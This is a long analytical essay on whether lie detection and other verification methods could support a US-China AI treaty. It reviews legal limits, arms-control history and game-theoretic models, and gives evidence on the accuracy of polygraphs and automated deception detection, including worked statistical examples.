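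These examples can support either side. Someone who agrees with Scher could say that governments run loyalty tests anyway, so better technology would at least clear more of the people who are telling the truth. But where disloyalty is the offence, a reliable detector would leave people with private doubts worse off, because they could no longer hope that the machine would miss them.

Questioners can also easily drift from asking about conduct to asking about beliefs. *Reduce AGI risks using modern lie detection technology*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests using brain scans to question researchers who work on artificial general intelligence, citing one company's claim of 99% accuracy. Its sample questions include "Are you a spy?", which is about conduct, but also "What does respecting democratic values mean to you?" If American inspectors could ask a researcher in Hangzhou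 that question, Chinese inspectors could presumably ask a researcher in San Francisco about the values of the Communist Party.

Some ordinary employers also use lie detectors. According to Hot Air's *The race to create a perfect lie detector* (2019), FedEx in Panama and Uber in Mexico used a product called EyeDetect to screen out drivers with criminal histories. The credit-rating agency Experian used it on staff in Colombia, and the Afghan government of the time was also a customer. Governments that sponsored better detectors for a treaty would probably improve products like this one too.

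Scher warns that bad actors could misuse some of his mechanisms for political repression or excessive surveillance, and he considers whistleblower schemes much safer. His disagreement with Baker and colleagues may partly depend on how bad the alternative is. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and anyone who thinks lie detection would noticeably reduce such a risk will tolerate a lot of potential for abuse. The case for lie detection is much weaker for someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely, or that interviews would add little to the other checks.

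### What the law already restricts

In the US, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that an employee take a lie detector test. It covers polygraphs, voice-stress analysers and similar devices. A lab that sent its researchers to treaty inspectors for testing would probably break this law unless Congress made an exception.

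The Act doesn't apply to the government as an employer, so the CIA and the NSA can test their own staff. It also lets federal agencies test employees of some defence and intelligence contractors. An OpenAI engineer has good protection from testing by OpenAI. If the government took over the leading AI projects, their researchers would lose this protection at the same time as a treaty made their knowledge more valuable.

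The European Union's AI Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would probably cover a lie detector that infers fear from an employee's voice, but it might not cover one that is said to recognise lies without inferring emotion. The Act treats AI polygraphs for police and border authorities as high-risk, so they are legal but have to meet requirements such as human oversight and record-keeping. It doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government could easily argue that treaty inspections fall under this exemption.

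Both laws would do more to stop a company from testing its staff than to stop a security service from testing dissidents, so a treaty would need its own safeguards.

### What safeguards would leave open

As one safeguard, Baker and colleagues would restrict interviews to a narrow scope agreed on by both sides. Employees could then tell their employer if the inspectors strayed from it, for example by trying to learn trade secrets. American polygraph law offers a model. In the few cases where a private employer may test someone, the examiner must let that person review every question beforehand and can't ask about politics, religion or union membership. But a list of agreed questions binds only the inspectors, and the researcher's own government could ask whatever it liked after they left.

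Scher and Thiergart recommend holding interviews in neutral settings and guaranteeing the researchers' safety. These measures make it harder for the home state to listen in or intimidate someone during the interview. They do much less for a researcher who has to return home afterwards or whose parents still live there, and offering the family asylum helps only if they can leave the country.

Under the draft treaty, the researcher's home state could also send an observer to prevent misconduct. This is reasonable, because a rival's officials would spend an hour with some of the country's most valuable experts and might try to recruit them as spies. But hardly anyone would expose a secret government project in front of an official from that government. A lie detector makes this worse, because an observer who sees the results learns which citizens it has flagged. The treaty could keep results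 from the observer, but then the home state could not challenge a false alarm. Private visits of the kind that Baker and colleagues propose would work better for whistleblowers, though a state that fears recruitment may refuse them.

Researchers would also need a real right to refuse the test. A treaty could promise that refusing wouldn't count against anyone, but inspectors would be unlikely to ignore it if everyone in one laboratory refused.

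These safeguards all govern how inspectors use a detector, but Baker and colleagues object to developing one at all. Inspectors could lock the machines in their own building, but governments that had paid for the research would know how to build more. Scher hopes to make public statements more credible, which would require a detector that works on recordings of people who never agreed to a test. That kind of detector would be even harder to contain. Anyone who had it could run it on a minister's speech or a dissident's phone call, and rules about venues or observers would not stop them.

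## The view that verification cannot supply the missing trust

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes need to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and Washington asked for seven. Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and the talks on a full ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

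People who favour layers of checks and people who favour questioning researchers both expect better tools to bring a deal closer. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, writes that rivals must first be able to trust each other and that verification technology "would make that trust possible". The sceptics think a deal depends mostly on other things. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks better tools could even make a deal harder to reach.

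### How better monitoring can make a deal harder

Daley has a modest agreement in mind. The US and China would declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Neither would have to slow down, but each would get some warning of what the other was about to build. Even here, he argues, four problems would feed each other:

1. Evidence of compliance also exposes secrets. To check the size of a run, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. This would also show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work.
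2. To protect these secrets, the inspected state limits what it shares, which leaves the inspectors in doubt.
3. Better AI analysis gets more out of whatever the state does share, so it finds more violations but also more secrets.
4. Opponents of the deal at home use the remaining doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which would expose more secrets.

The third and least familiar problem is that even a series of summary reports might reveal how often a lab runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images, job advertisements and data on electricity use. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with much better AI. A cautious government would therefore have to guess what a future system could infer from a report before deciding what to share.

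For the fourth, Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. During the test-ban debates, experts knew that a state could muffle an explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and that any chance of it was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to do unnoticed and what would happen to a state that was caught. Both sides had technical arguments, but the science alone couldn't determine how much risk to accept. An AI treaty would face a similar argument, for example over training runs split between dozens of small sites. Some objections would expose real defects, but others would come from people who wanted the treaty to fail.

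Washington already has opponents of such a treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, argues that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while the US obeys its own laws. A high enough detection rate would at least partly answer this objection, though not the one in the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which supports talks but says they must not include "binding commitments, and verifiable metrics" under any circumstances.

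Daley's loop is plausible, but he doesn't measure how strong any of its links are. If inspectors could get a reliable answer about compliance and learn nothing else, the first problem would mostly disappear and the others would shrink. Lawfare describes privacy-preserving computation as a way to do this. Daley thinks it is still conjecture that any such method would hold up against a hostile state.

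### When a deal can exist

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) model the conflict between assurance and secrecy mathematically. Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing not to arm. The usual explanation for why they rarely do is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can always let inspectors in to show that it isn't cheating, but it may not be able to stop them from learning other things that would help an enemy.

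In their model, one state could arm and the other watches it. A deal has to pass two tests. The first is that inspectors must catch cheating often enough to deter it. Leaving out the discount for future gains, the condition is:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the inspectors catch an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the most the other side can offer as a reward for keeping the deal, G is what successful cheating would gain compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

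As an invented example, suppose that λ is 20%, S is 20, k is 2 and G is 50. The condition becomes 4 + 16τ ≥ 8, so inspectors have to catch at least 25% of unfinished attempts. If G rises to 90 and nothing else changes, they have to catch at least 75%.

The second test is that inspections mustn't reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or use what it learned to join the arms race, than keep the deal. A deal with inspections is possible only if deterring cheating takes no more openness than is safe. If deterrence requires catching 75% of attempts, but inspections good enough to catch 60% would already reveal too much, no level of inspection will work. A deal can still work if a state's own spies and satellites can catch enough cheating without the rival having to open anything.

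Without the second test, some deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat. A state could open itself to inspection until its rival was certain to notice any cheating, and it would lose nothing by doing so. This partly answers the argument that an AI treaty is hopeless because the winner takes everything. A bigger prize requires inspectors to catch more violations, but the deal fails only if they can't do so safely.

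Coe and Vaynman find the pattern in several periods of history. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them. The powers failed to limit military aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how badly its military stocks had run down. A large data centre is as easy to spot as a battleship, but like an aircraft factory it can switch uses, since the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model.

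The trade-off can also make an honest state look guilty. Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s largely because they threatened Saddam Hussein's personal security, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons programmes that Iraq had in fact suspended. An AI lab that turned inspectors away might also be protecting a secret unrelated to the treaty.

These cases show that the trade-off is common, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and the cases can't show how severe the trade-off would be for AI. Two of the model's assumptions probably make a deal look easier than it would be. Weapons in the model are purely an expense, whereas AI earns its developers a lot of money, so giving some of it up would leave less for both sides to gain from a deal. The model also leaves out false alarms, which would sometimes get a state punished when it had kept its word.

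But negotiators can change how much an inspection reveals. The United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections of medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, but accepted a narrower version in 1987. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third party that would see everything and report only whether a state had complied. An AI inspector might do this if both sides trusted it.

### What negotiators expect

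Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms control negotiators about a US-China treaty on AI. They report that the negotiators don't expect one if things continue as they are. Any treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Jeremie Harris told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that this makes a treaty a "non-starter".

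The brothers think a deal directly between Trump and Xi is more likely, but only after a disaster. Jeremie Harris's example is an AI incident that leaves 93 million people without power for a month and kills two million. Trump would then want to be sure that China had stopped, and Harris says the technology to check this with confidence doesn't exist today. The brothers are therefore sceptical about a treaty, but they want the US to start preparing now to enforce a deal by getting the tools ready.

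Chris McGuire, who was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during Trump's first term, is also pessimistic. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, he calls a deal extremely unlikely today, though he thinks Washington can improve the odds.

Seth Center led the State Department's delegation to the 2024 US-China talks on AI in Geneva. He says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese side sought geopolitical advantage. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese delegates dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that Beijing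 naturally sees any American proposal for limits as a trap.

McGuire, Center and Sullivan are all American, and a Chinese negotiator might describe the same meeting differently. The Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that Chinese state media denounced Amodei's call for a slowdown as a ploy to hold China back. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai told the same reporters that agreement on concrete joint steps was unlikely and "might also need some accident or crisis", which is close to what the Harris brothers expect.

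The situation has improved somewhat since Geneva. Center says that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and that China's leaders discuss them a little more openly. The two governments also agreed in November 2024 that AI should stay out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

Better sensors seem unlikely to win over the Senate or convince Beijing that an American proposal isn't a trap. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that the question of whether adversaries will negotiate at all comes before the question of how to enforce an agreement. Even experienced arms controllers now have little to build on. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*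 (2026) judges that rebuilding the old treaty system is unlikely to work now that there are three major nuclear powers.

Verification could still be useful if a treaty failed. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that a layered arrangement, not a single arms control treaty, will emerge over at least a year or two. Parts of it might need checks, and the emergency deal the Harris brothers describe would need them too.

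In Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, the American writer Robert Wright has a different reason for thinking that verification isn't enough. He accepts that hostile countries can make narrow agreements, as the US and the Soviet Union did, but he doubts that they will keep anyone safe as AI advances. He thinks the wider relationship has to improve too.

### Who decides what the evidence means

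Plan A would produce far more evidence than any past treaty, but officials whose careers and loyalties could bias them would still have to interpret it. Suppose a monitored data centre uses 4% more electricity than its declared work can explain. The meter might be faulty, or the owner might be hiding something. An official who spent three years negotiating the treaty has a reason to blame the meter, while a general who opposed the treaty has a reason to suspect cheating.

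The plan's appendix on how it might fail includes several failures of this sort, in which the monitoring works but the people responsible explain away what it shows. Regulators defer too much to the companies they oversee. Decision-makers approve safety arguments because they want their own projects to succeed. One leader decides it is time to race ahead and dares the rest of the world to stop him.

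Plan A's threat to destroy a cheater's computers works only if someone is willing to declare a violation, and ambiguous evidence gives a reluctant government an excuse not to. This is a problem even if, as a defender of the plan could argue, the threat doesn't depend on anyone's good character.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that American governments have often been reluctant in this way. To protect the arms control process, it says, they avoid calling out violations and keep to agreements long after their opponents have stopped. The institute is a longstanding critic of arms control and may overstate the pattern. But if inspectors catch 90% of violations and the government acts on half of those, a cheat faces consequences only 45% of the time, well below the roughly 78% needed in the earlier example with a head start worth 10.

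Officials can also make the opposite mistake. Before the invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies found little direct evidence of active weapons programmes, but they still believed the programmes existed because they knew Iraq had been good at hiding them in the past. A government that reasons this way about secret AI projects can never be reassured by an inspection.

### The reply from nuclear verification

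Many specialists in nuclear weapons accept much of this and still think the work worthwhile. *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter Panda (2026) wrote with James McKeon, agrees that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, at home and abroad. But Panda and McKeon conclude from that history that good verification avoids worst-case thinking and that technical work should start even when a political opportunity seems unlikely.

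The more dangerous a technology is, the harder it is for a government to set aside the worst thing a rival might do with it. But a treaty that has to rule out every imaginable trick will never pass, and a treaty may not need to rule them all out. None of the earlier payoff examples required inspectors to catch every violation.

Detection has to be near-perfect if an undetected head start is valuable enough. If the head start is worth 100 instead of 10, inspectors have to catch about 98% of violations. Daley concedes that his own proposal has a similar limit, since advance warning appeals to both sides only if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. Otherwise the leading country has little reason to take part.

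Daley's advice to start early is easier to accept. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is moving too fast for a twenty-year programme, so he proposes short rounds of testing, which could begin as separate national or unofficial exercises. Scientists, labs and chip makers would measure what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. The inspected side could also check what the inspectors had collected and kept.

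Daley expects these measures to slow his loop but not break it. Opponents would find it harder to raise a new technical objection each time a deal came close, because test results would already exist to check it against. The Harris brothers' forecast makes early work look even more valuable, because two leaders who struck a deal in the weeks after a disaster could use only the tools that already existed.

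### Five disputed questions

No experiment can settle how much doubt a government should accept. But the people who favour layered checks, those who want to question researchers and those who doubt that either can replace trust also disagree about five questions of fact:

- Can a machine tell whether a person is lying reliably enough to be worth using on researchers and officials?
- Can AI inspect a rival's code and chips without giving away secrets that the rival has good reason to protect?
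- Can both sides believe the AI systems involved, including the inspectors and the models under inspection?
- Could a state hide a secret AI project long enough to gain a serious advantage from it?
- Do rivals who keep passing each other's inspections come to trust each other, or do they only become more confident about what the inspectors can see?

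## Whether a machine can tell that a person is lying

Every lie detector records something that may change when people lie, such as heart rate or choice of words, and a person or program then infers whether a lie caused the change. For a treaty, that inference would have to be right fairly often about researchers and officials who have had time to rehearse and could go to prison for telling the truth.

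People are poor at detecting lies unaided. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled about 200 studies in which people judged, without equipment, whether someone was lying. The judges were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A machine could easily be more accurate than that and still be no use to an inspector.

### What the machines record

| Method | What it records | What else can cause the same reading |
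|---|---|---|
| Polygraph | Breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating | Fear of the test, anger, frustration |
| Brain imaging | Blood flow or electrical activity in the brain | Any mental effort or strong emotion |
| Voice analysis | Pitch, tremor, pauses | Tiredness, a cold, speaking a foreign language |
| Face and eye analysis | Brief expressions, gaze, pupil size | Emotion, concentration, lighting |
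| Language models reading transcripts | Wording, amount of detail, contradictions | Education, personality, an interpreter's choices |

A polygraph examiner compares the body's reactions to harmless questions with its reactions to the ones that matter. Clubic's *Le Pentagone veut moderniser son polygraphe avec l'IA* describes how a person can beat the test by pressing on a drawing pin hidden in a shoe during the harmless questions. This exaggerates the reactions to those questions, so the reactions to the serious ones no longer stand out. Nerves can cause the opposite error, making a truthful person seem to be lying. The psychologist David Lykken spent much of his career studying the test's limits. His main point, as the Federation of American Scientists summarises it, is that no set of bodily responses is unique to deception.

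To measure how often a lie detection test is right, researchers need to know who was lying, and outside the laboratory they seldom do. George Maschke, for example, had held a US security clearance for more than 11 years when he applied to join the FBI. In 1995, according to Undark's *Polygraphs Aren't Very Accurate. Are There Better Options?* (2026), an examiner told him that the polygraph showed deception about classified information and his contacts with foreign intelligence agencies. Maschke says he told the truth, but nobody else can be sure.

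Brain scanners record activity closer to where a lie begins, but they can't distinguish the effort of inventing an answer from the effort of struggling to remember a true one. Clubic reports that brain scans, thermal cameras and pupil tracking have all failed to give reliable results outside the laboratory. The company mentioned earlier, which claimed 99% accuracy for brain scans, would need to repeat that result on people with something serious to hide.

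Voice analysis has the worst reputation. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed several lie detection technologies and called voice stress analysis useless. According to the Federation of American Scientists, JASON said a foil-covered cardboard box would be far cheaper and might still frighten people into honesty.

Claims that faces reveal lies rest largely on the psychologist Paul Ekman's idea that expressions lasting a fraction of a second reveal emotions a person is trying to hide. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* (2026) reports that the American government spent $900 million between 2007 and 2013 teaching airport security officers to spot suspicious passengers using 94 criteria, including these brief expressions. The programme led to racial profiling, and the government never showed scientifically that it could work. Even with a perfect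 reading of fear on an engineer's face, an inspector wouldn't know what the engineer was afraid of.

Eye tracking has had more careful testing, without much success so far. EyeDetect, a commercial product that several employers have used on staff, films the eyes with infrared cameras while people answer questions on a screen. The Intercept (2023) reports that a member of the maker's advisory board said in 2020 that he didn't use it because there was little data, mostly from one laboratory. By 2022 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency was testing the approach on its personnel. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization* quotes budget documents that describe the results as mixed.

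### Polygraphs for incidents and polygraphs for screening

The US National Research Council published the standard review of the polygraph in 2003. Digital Trends' *The Pentagon wants an AI lie detector* reports that the review found limited and weak evidence for the polygraph's accuracy in security screening. But the review also found that tests about a specific incident did much better than chance with people who had not been trained to beat them. JASON drew the same distinction between screening and tests about a specific incident.

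In a specific test, an examiner might ask whether someone took the money from a particular safe on Tuesday. In screening, the examiner asks whether someone has ever done anything of a certain kind, and honest people may react to such a question because they are searching their memories for borderline cases. "Have you done any restricted research since the treaty took effect?" is a screening question, and it would be especially hard for a researcher who isn't sure what the treaty restricts.

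Inspectors could sometimes make their questions more specific. If a satellite had photographed a suspicious building, they could show an engineer the plans of five buildings and see whether the engineer reacted more strongly to one of them. Lykken rated tests like this more highly, because they look for knowledge that only a guilty person would have. But asking the question would reveal to the host state which building the inspectors had found. Inspectors also need a lead before they can ask it, and they most need help when they don't have one.

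The National Research Council also considered a workforce of 10,000 that included 10 spies. At the accuracy it assumed, a polygraph set to catch 8 of the spies would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees. The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, claims an accuracy of 80% to 94%. Clubic notes that even this accuracy could lead to tens of thousands of false accusations among the Pentagon's 2.8 million staff. That estimate seems low because if everyone took the test and it wrongly flagged 6% of truthful people, about 168,000 would fail.

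### What transcripts reveal

Text is easier to collect than brain scans, and it has by far the largest body of recent evidence. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of programs that classify written or transcribed statements as true or false. It pools results from 3,653 programs, tested on 97 collections of statements, and estimates an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements are lies.

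That is much better than people manage unaided, but there are several reasons to expect less from a treaty interview:

- Only about one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.
- About 42% of reports dealt with fake reviews, and 82% used only English.
- Face-to-face and other offline experiments, which are closer to an interview, had a predicted accuracy of 62%, against about 80% for online ones. The estimate for offline experiments has a wide margin of error.
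- Testing a program on a new collection of statements lowered its accuracy by nearly five percentage points on average, and some earlier studies found that it fell to chance when the topic changed.

Some of the best lie-detection scores may have little to do with lying. The most heavily reused dataset combines genuine hotel reviews from Tripadvisor with fake ones written for pay, so a program could score well by learning to tell holidaymakers from paid writers.

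Larger AI models haven't helped much. Loconte and colleagues found that the kind of language models behind chatbots, mostly used by asking them for a verdict, did about one point worse than older statistical methods. Smaller language models trained for the task did 3.5 points better. Scoring transcripts by hand also levels off at about 70%, which suggests that the words may not contain much more evidence.

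The pooled programs also performed poorly when lies were rare. When 90% of a collection belonged to one class, their predicted accuracy was 83.6%, below the 90% a program would have scored by always choosing the larger class. In a treaty interview, honest answers would probably outnumber lies by far more than nine to one.

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested whether language models detect lies better when they can consult the scientific literature. Four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, judged 700 statements, split evenly between true and false where possible. They judged every statement using each of seven theories of lying, both with and without relevant passages from the theory's main publications. Overall accuracy was 54.6%, about the same as people's, and the passages made no difference.

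But the choice of theory strongly affected how often the models called statements true, from 32% under one theory to 88% under another, while accuracy stayed between 51% and 59%. An American and a Chinese inspector could run the same model on the same interviews with different instructions and accuse very different numbers of people, without either being much better at finding the liars.

### New speakers and real stakes

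Programs that also use video and sound can look much better. *DecepGPT* (2026) describes one that reached 87.8% on clips of real, high-stakes courtroom testimony. When its developers trained it on two other collections and tested it on a third, it averaged about 60% across the three combinations. A treaty detector would always face material unlike its training data, because nobody has recordings of researchers lying about secret AI projects. *SVC 2025* (2025) describes a competition focused on this failure to transfer to new settings and populations.

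The courtroom scores also deserve some suspicion. Markowitz and Levine report that the language models tested in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) scored close to 80% on the trial recordings but only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and on people's opinions of their friends. High stakes might make lies easier to spot. But researchers who use trial recordings often have to infer who lied from the court's decision, so a program may partly be learning which witnesses courts tend to disbelieve.

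*Lie detection and language models* (Philosophy bear, 2026) reports a recent result that points the other way. It used a collection of statements by 80 volunteers, who each described people they liked and disliked, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Human viewers judged 51.8% of the statements correctly. The blogger fed transcripts to a small language model and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, which judged 74.8% correctly. Accuracy rose to 87.4% when the classifier compared two statements by the same speaker, one true and one false, and to 94.3% when it also used that speaker's other two statements, already labelled true or false. The blogger calls the last figure provisional.

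Inspectors could copy this approach by first recording a researcher making statements known to be true or false. But the classifier seems to detect whether speakers like the person they are describing, and uses that to predict whether they are lying. An official who denies that a data centre exists may have no comparable feeling about it to detect. The experiment is also one person's informal work, so others should try to reproduce it before a government relies on it.

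A flag can also change how its readers act. Researchers led by the University of Würzburg trained a language model to classify statements about people's weekend plans and reported an accuracy of about 67%. Volunteers who judged the statements without the program were reluctant to accuse anyone of lying. When the program was available, most volunteers didn't request its prediction, but those who did relied on it consistently when deciding whom to accuse. An inspector who requested a lie detector test would be in a similar position, and might find it hard to treat a flag as a minor reason for another conversation.

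### From the border to the Pentagon

Governments have twice tried to use automated lie detection at borders. The European Union funded iBorderCtrl, in which an animated border guard questioned travellers by webcam and a program called Silent Talker calculated a deception score from their faces. An early test reportedly had only 32 participants and an accuracy of about 75%. The American system, AVATAR, was a kiosk that questioned travellers and monitored them with several sensors. Qubit's *Mesterséges intelligenciával felturbózott hazugságvizsgálót vetne be az amerikai hadügyminisztérium* (2026) reports that both projects ended quietly.

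Neither project seems to have led to published evidence that the scores picked out real smugglers among ordinary travellers. Border guards can at least check a score by searching the traveller's suitcase, but inspectors asking about a covert project would usually have no similar way to check whether the machine was right.

The Pentagon wants to modernise the polygraph. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*, reports that it has requested $30.3 million over five years for a programme called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next. Congress had not approved the request by late September. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which does background checks for the federal government, would run the programme. Sensors would take readings without touching the person, and AI would help score the readings. Two companies have been building prototypes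 since 2023. One says it can measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, and the other's device tracks head movement, facial temperature and pore activity.

For a while the plans seemed to go further. Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026) describes declassified slides on AI that looks for "deceptive speech". One slide shows an animated interviewer questioning a security clearance applicant while language models analyse the video, sound and transcript. In July a Pentagon official was still praising AI analysis of emotion and deception, and said the models had been trained mainly on volunteers in laboratory studies.

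The agency then narrowed its account in a statement that Military Times reported on 5 October. It said that current research on "Modernizing Polygraph" did not include generative AI, large language models, facial coding, micro-expressions or voice analysis, but that it would keep watching those technologies in case they became useful. The statement didn't mention the other kinds of AI that, according to the slides, researchers had been developing to scan speech and writing. The agency declined to explain the project's scope, so it isn't clear whether "Modernizing Polygraph" covers everything in the budget request.

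If the statement is accurate, mostly the old polygraph remains, with new sensors and automated scoring. Automation may make the scores more consistent, but consistent scores can still be wrong. Qubit reports that Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University, told MIT Technology Review that the records of earlier tests don't show whether their results were correct. A program trained on those records would learn to imitate past examiners, including their mistakes.

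Polygraphs may still be useful to an employer because they make people confess. In Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, a former CIA officer who took about a dozen of them writes that otherwise strong applicants have volunteered minor offences after an examiner mentioned an odd reading. This depends on people believing that the machine works or fearing what will happen if they fail. A treaty would weaken that belief, because scientists from both sides would want to examine the detector and would publish its error rates. It could keep people afraid of failing only by accepting much of the potential for abuse that worries Baker and colleagues.

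### Whom to question

The figures in this example are invented and optimistic about the detector's accuracy. Suppose a detector flags 80% of people who lie and 15% of people who tell the truth. If half the people tested were lying, it would be right 82.5% of the time, well above the average for text classifiers. Now suppose inspectors question 2,000 staff of AI companies about covert projects, and everyone denies knowing of one.

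| | 20 of the 2,000 know of a project | There is no project |
|---|---|---|
| Liars flagged | 16 | 0 |
| Truthful people flagged | 297 | 300 |
| Total flagged | 313 | 300 |

The inspectors see only the total. Even if there were no project, chance would typically move the total about 16 above or below 300, so they can learn almost nothing from a result of 313. A flagged person has only about a 5% chance of being one of the liars, which is no basis for accusing a state.

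Suppose the inspectors question only 20 officials, chosen because any covert project would need the approval of all of them. They might include the ministers responsible for energy and defence and the officials who allocate chips. If there is no project, the detector should flag about 3 of the 20. If there is a project and all 20 deny it, the detector should flag about 16. The chance of 16 or more flags if all 20 are telling the truth is less than one in a billion.

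The inspectors could raise an alarm at 8 flags rather than waiting for 16. That threshold would wrongly accuse a truthful group about 0.6% of the time and almost never miss a lying one. The same detector failed with the 2,000 staff, but it works much better here because either all 20 officials are lying or none is, so each test gives more evidence about the same question.

This is the strongest argument for lie detection in a treaty, and it suggests Scher is right to include senior officials among those he would test. Like the earlier calculations for layered checks, it holds only if the errors are independent, and a state that controls all 20 officials can easily make the tests fail together.

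### How the errors come to be shared

Coaching is the most obvious way to lower the detection rate. The same trainer could teach all 20 officials to exaggerate their reactions to harmless questions, or to give short answers with little detail for a language model to analyse. If this cut the detection rate from 80% to 20%, the detector would flag about 4 of the 20 officials when they were all lying, compared with 3 if there were no project and they were all telling the truth.

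The possibility of coaching would also make it harder for an honest state to reassure a rival. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance of a covert project, and a minister who would certainly know about it denies it and passes the test. The rival's estimate should fall to about 6% if it assumes the minister was not coached, but only to about 19% if it suspects that coaching has cut the detection rate to 20%. An honest minister has no obvious way to prove that they were not coached.

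Keeping officials ignorant of the project works just as well and requires no acting. If only 3 of the 20 know about it, the detector should flag about 5 people in all, well within the range expected by chance if all 20 were truthful.

Shared stress causes the opposite mistake. Suppose the president dismissed two ministers the week before, or the state's newspapers have warned that anyone who fails will be treated as a traitor. If the stress raised the false-alarm rate to 60%, the detector would flag about 12 of 20 truthful officials, and the alarm, set at 8 flags, would go off about 98% of the time. The inspectors would probably read those 12 flags as strong evidence of a violation.

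One way to check whether stress caused the flags would be to question 20 similar people who couldn't know about a covert project, on the same day and in the same building. If stress was the cause, the detector should flag both groups often. But a question about secret data centres may not frighten a defence minister and a fisheries minister equally, even when neither has anything to hide.

The last problem arises if the host state picks the interviewees. If the detector catches 80% of liars, the host could obtain a copy, rehearse with 100 officials who know about the project, and send the 20 or so who pass. Most of them would pass again if passing depends on a stable trait, such as a calm temperament. Letting the inspectors name interviewees at short notice would help, though the host could still promote calm liars to the posts that inspectors are likely to ask about.

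Repeating the test on the same official doesn't solve these problems. An official who passes because of a calm temperament will still be calm next week, and one who fails from nerves will probably be more nervous the second time.

### A trial that could settle it

Most studies of lie detection report how often a program classifies individual strangers correctly. The parties to a treaty would need to know how often the whole procedure gives the right answer about a group that has been prepared to deceive and may be hiding one secret. A trial could measure this directly.

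The organisers could recruit 100 teams of 20 people from several countries, ideally including staff of AI labs and government agencies. They would randomly assign 50 teams to do forbidden work and conceal it, and the other 50 to do similar work that was allowed. The work would have to take weeks, so that people had real memories to hide and colleagues to protect. Every team would earn a substantial bonus if the inspectors cleared it.

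Professional coaches would prepare some of the concealing teams, and in others only a few members would know about the forbidden work. The organisers would put some of the honest teams under pressure, for example by telling them that another team had just failed. The inspectors would know none of this. They would question people in their own languages, and half the time they would work without the machine, so that the organisers could see whether it added anything to a good interview.

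Loconte and colleagues recommend freezing a program before anyone collects the new data and publishing the analysis plan in advance. Both steps would be essential here, because a developer who could adjust the detector afterwards would almost certainly find a setting that worked on that data. The training data should also contain no recordings of the participants.

The sponsors should also agree on a pass mark. They might require the detector to flag at least 60% of coached liars and no more than 20% of truthful people under stress. If errors were independent, an alarm triggered by 8 flags out of 20 would catch about 98% of lying teams and go off for about 3% of honest ones. The trial would measure how far results with real teams fell short of those figures. Fifty honest teams are barely enough, because even if none of them set off the alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high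 as about 6%.

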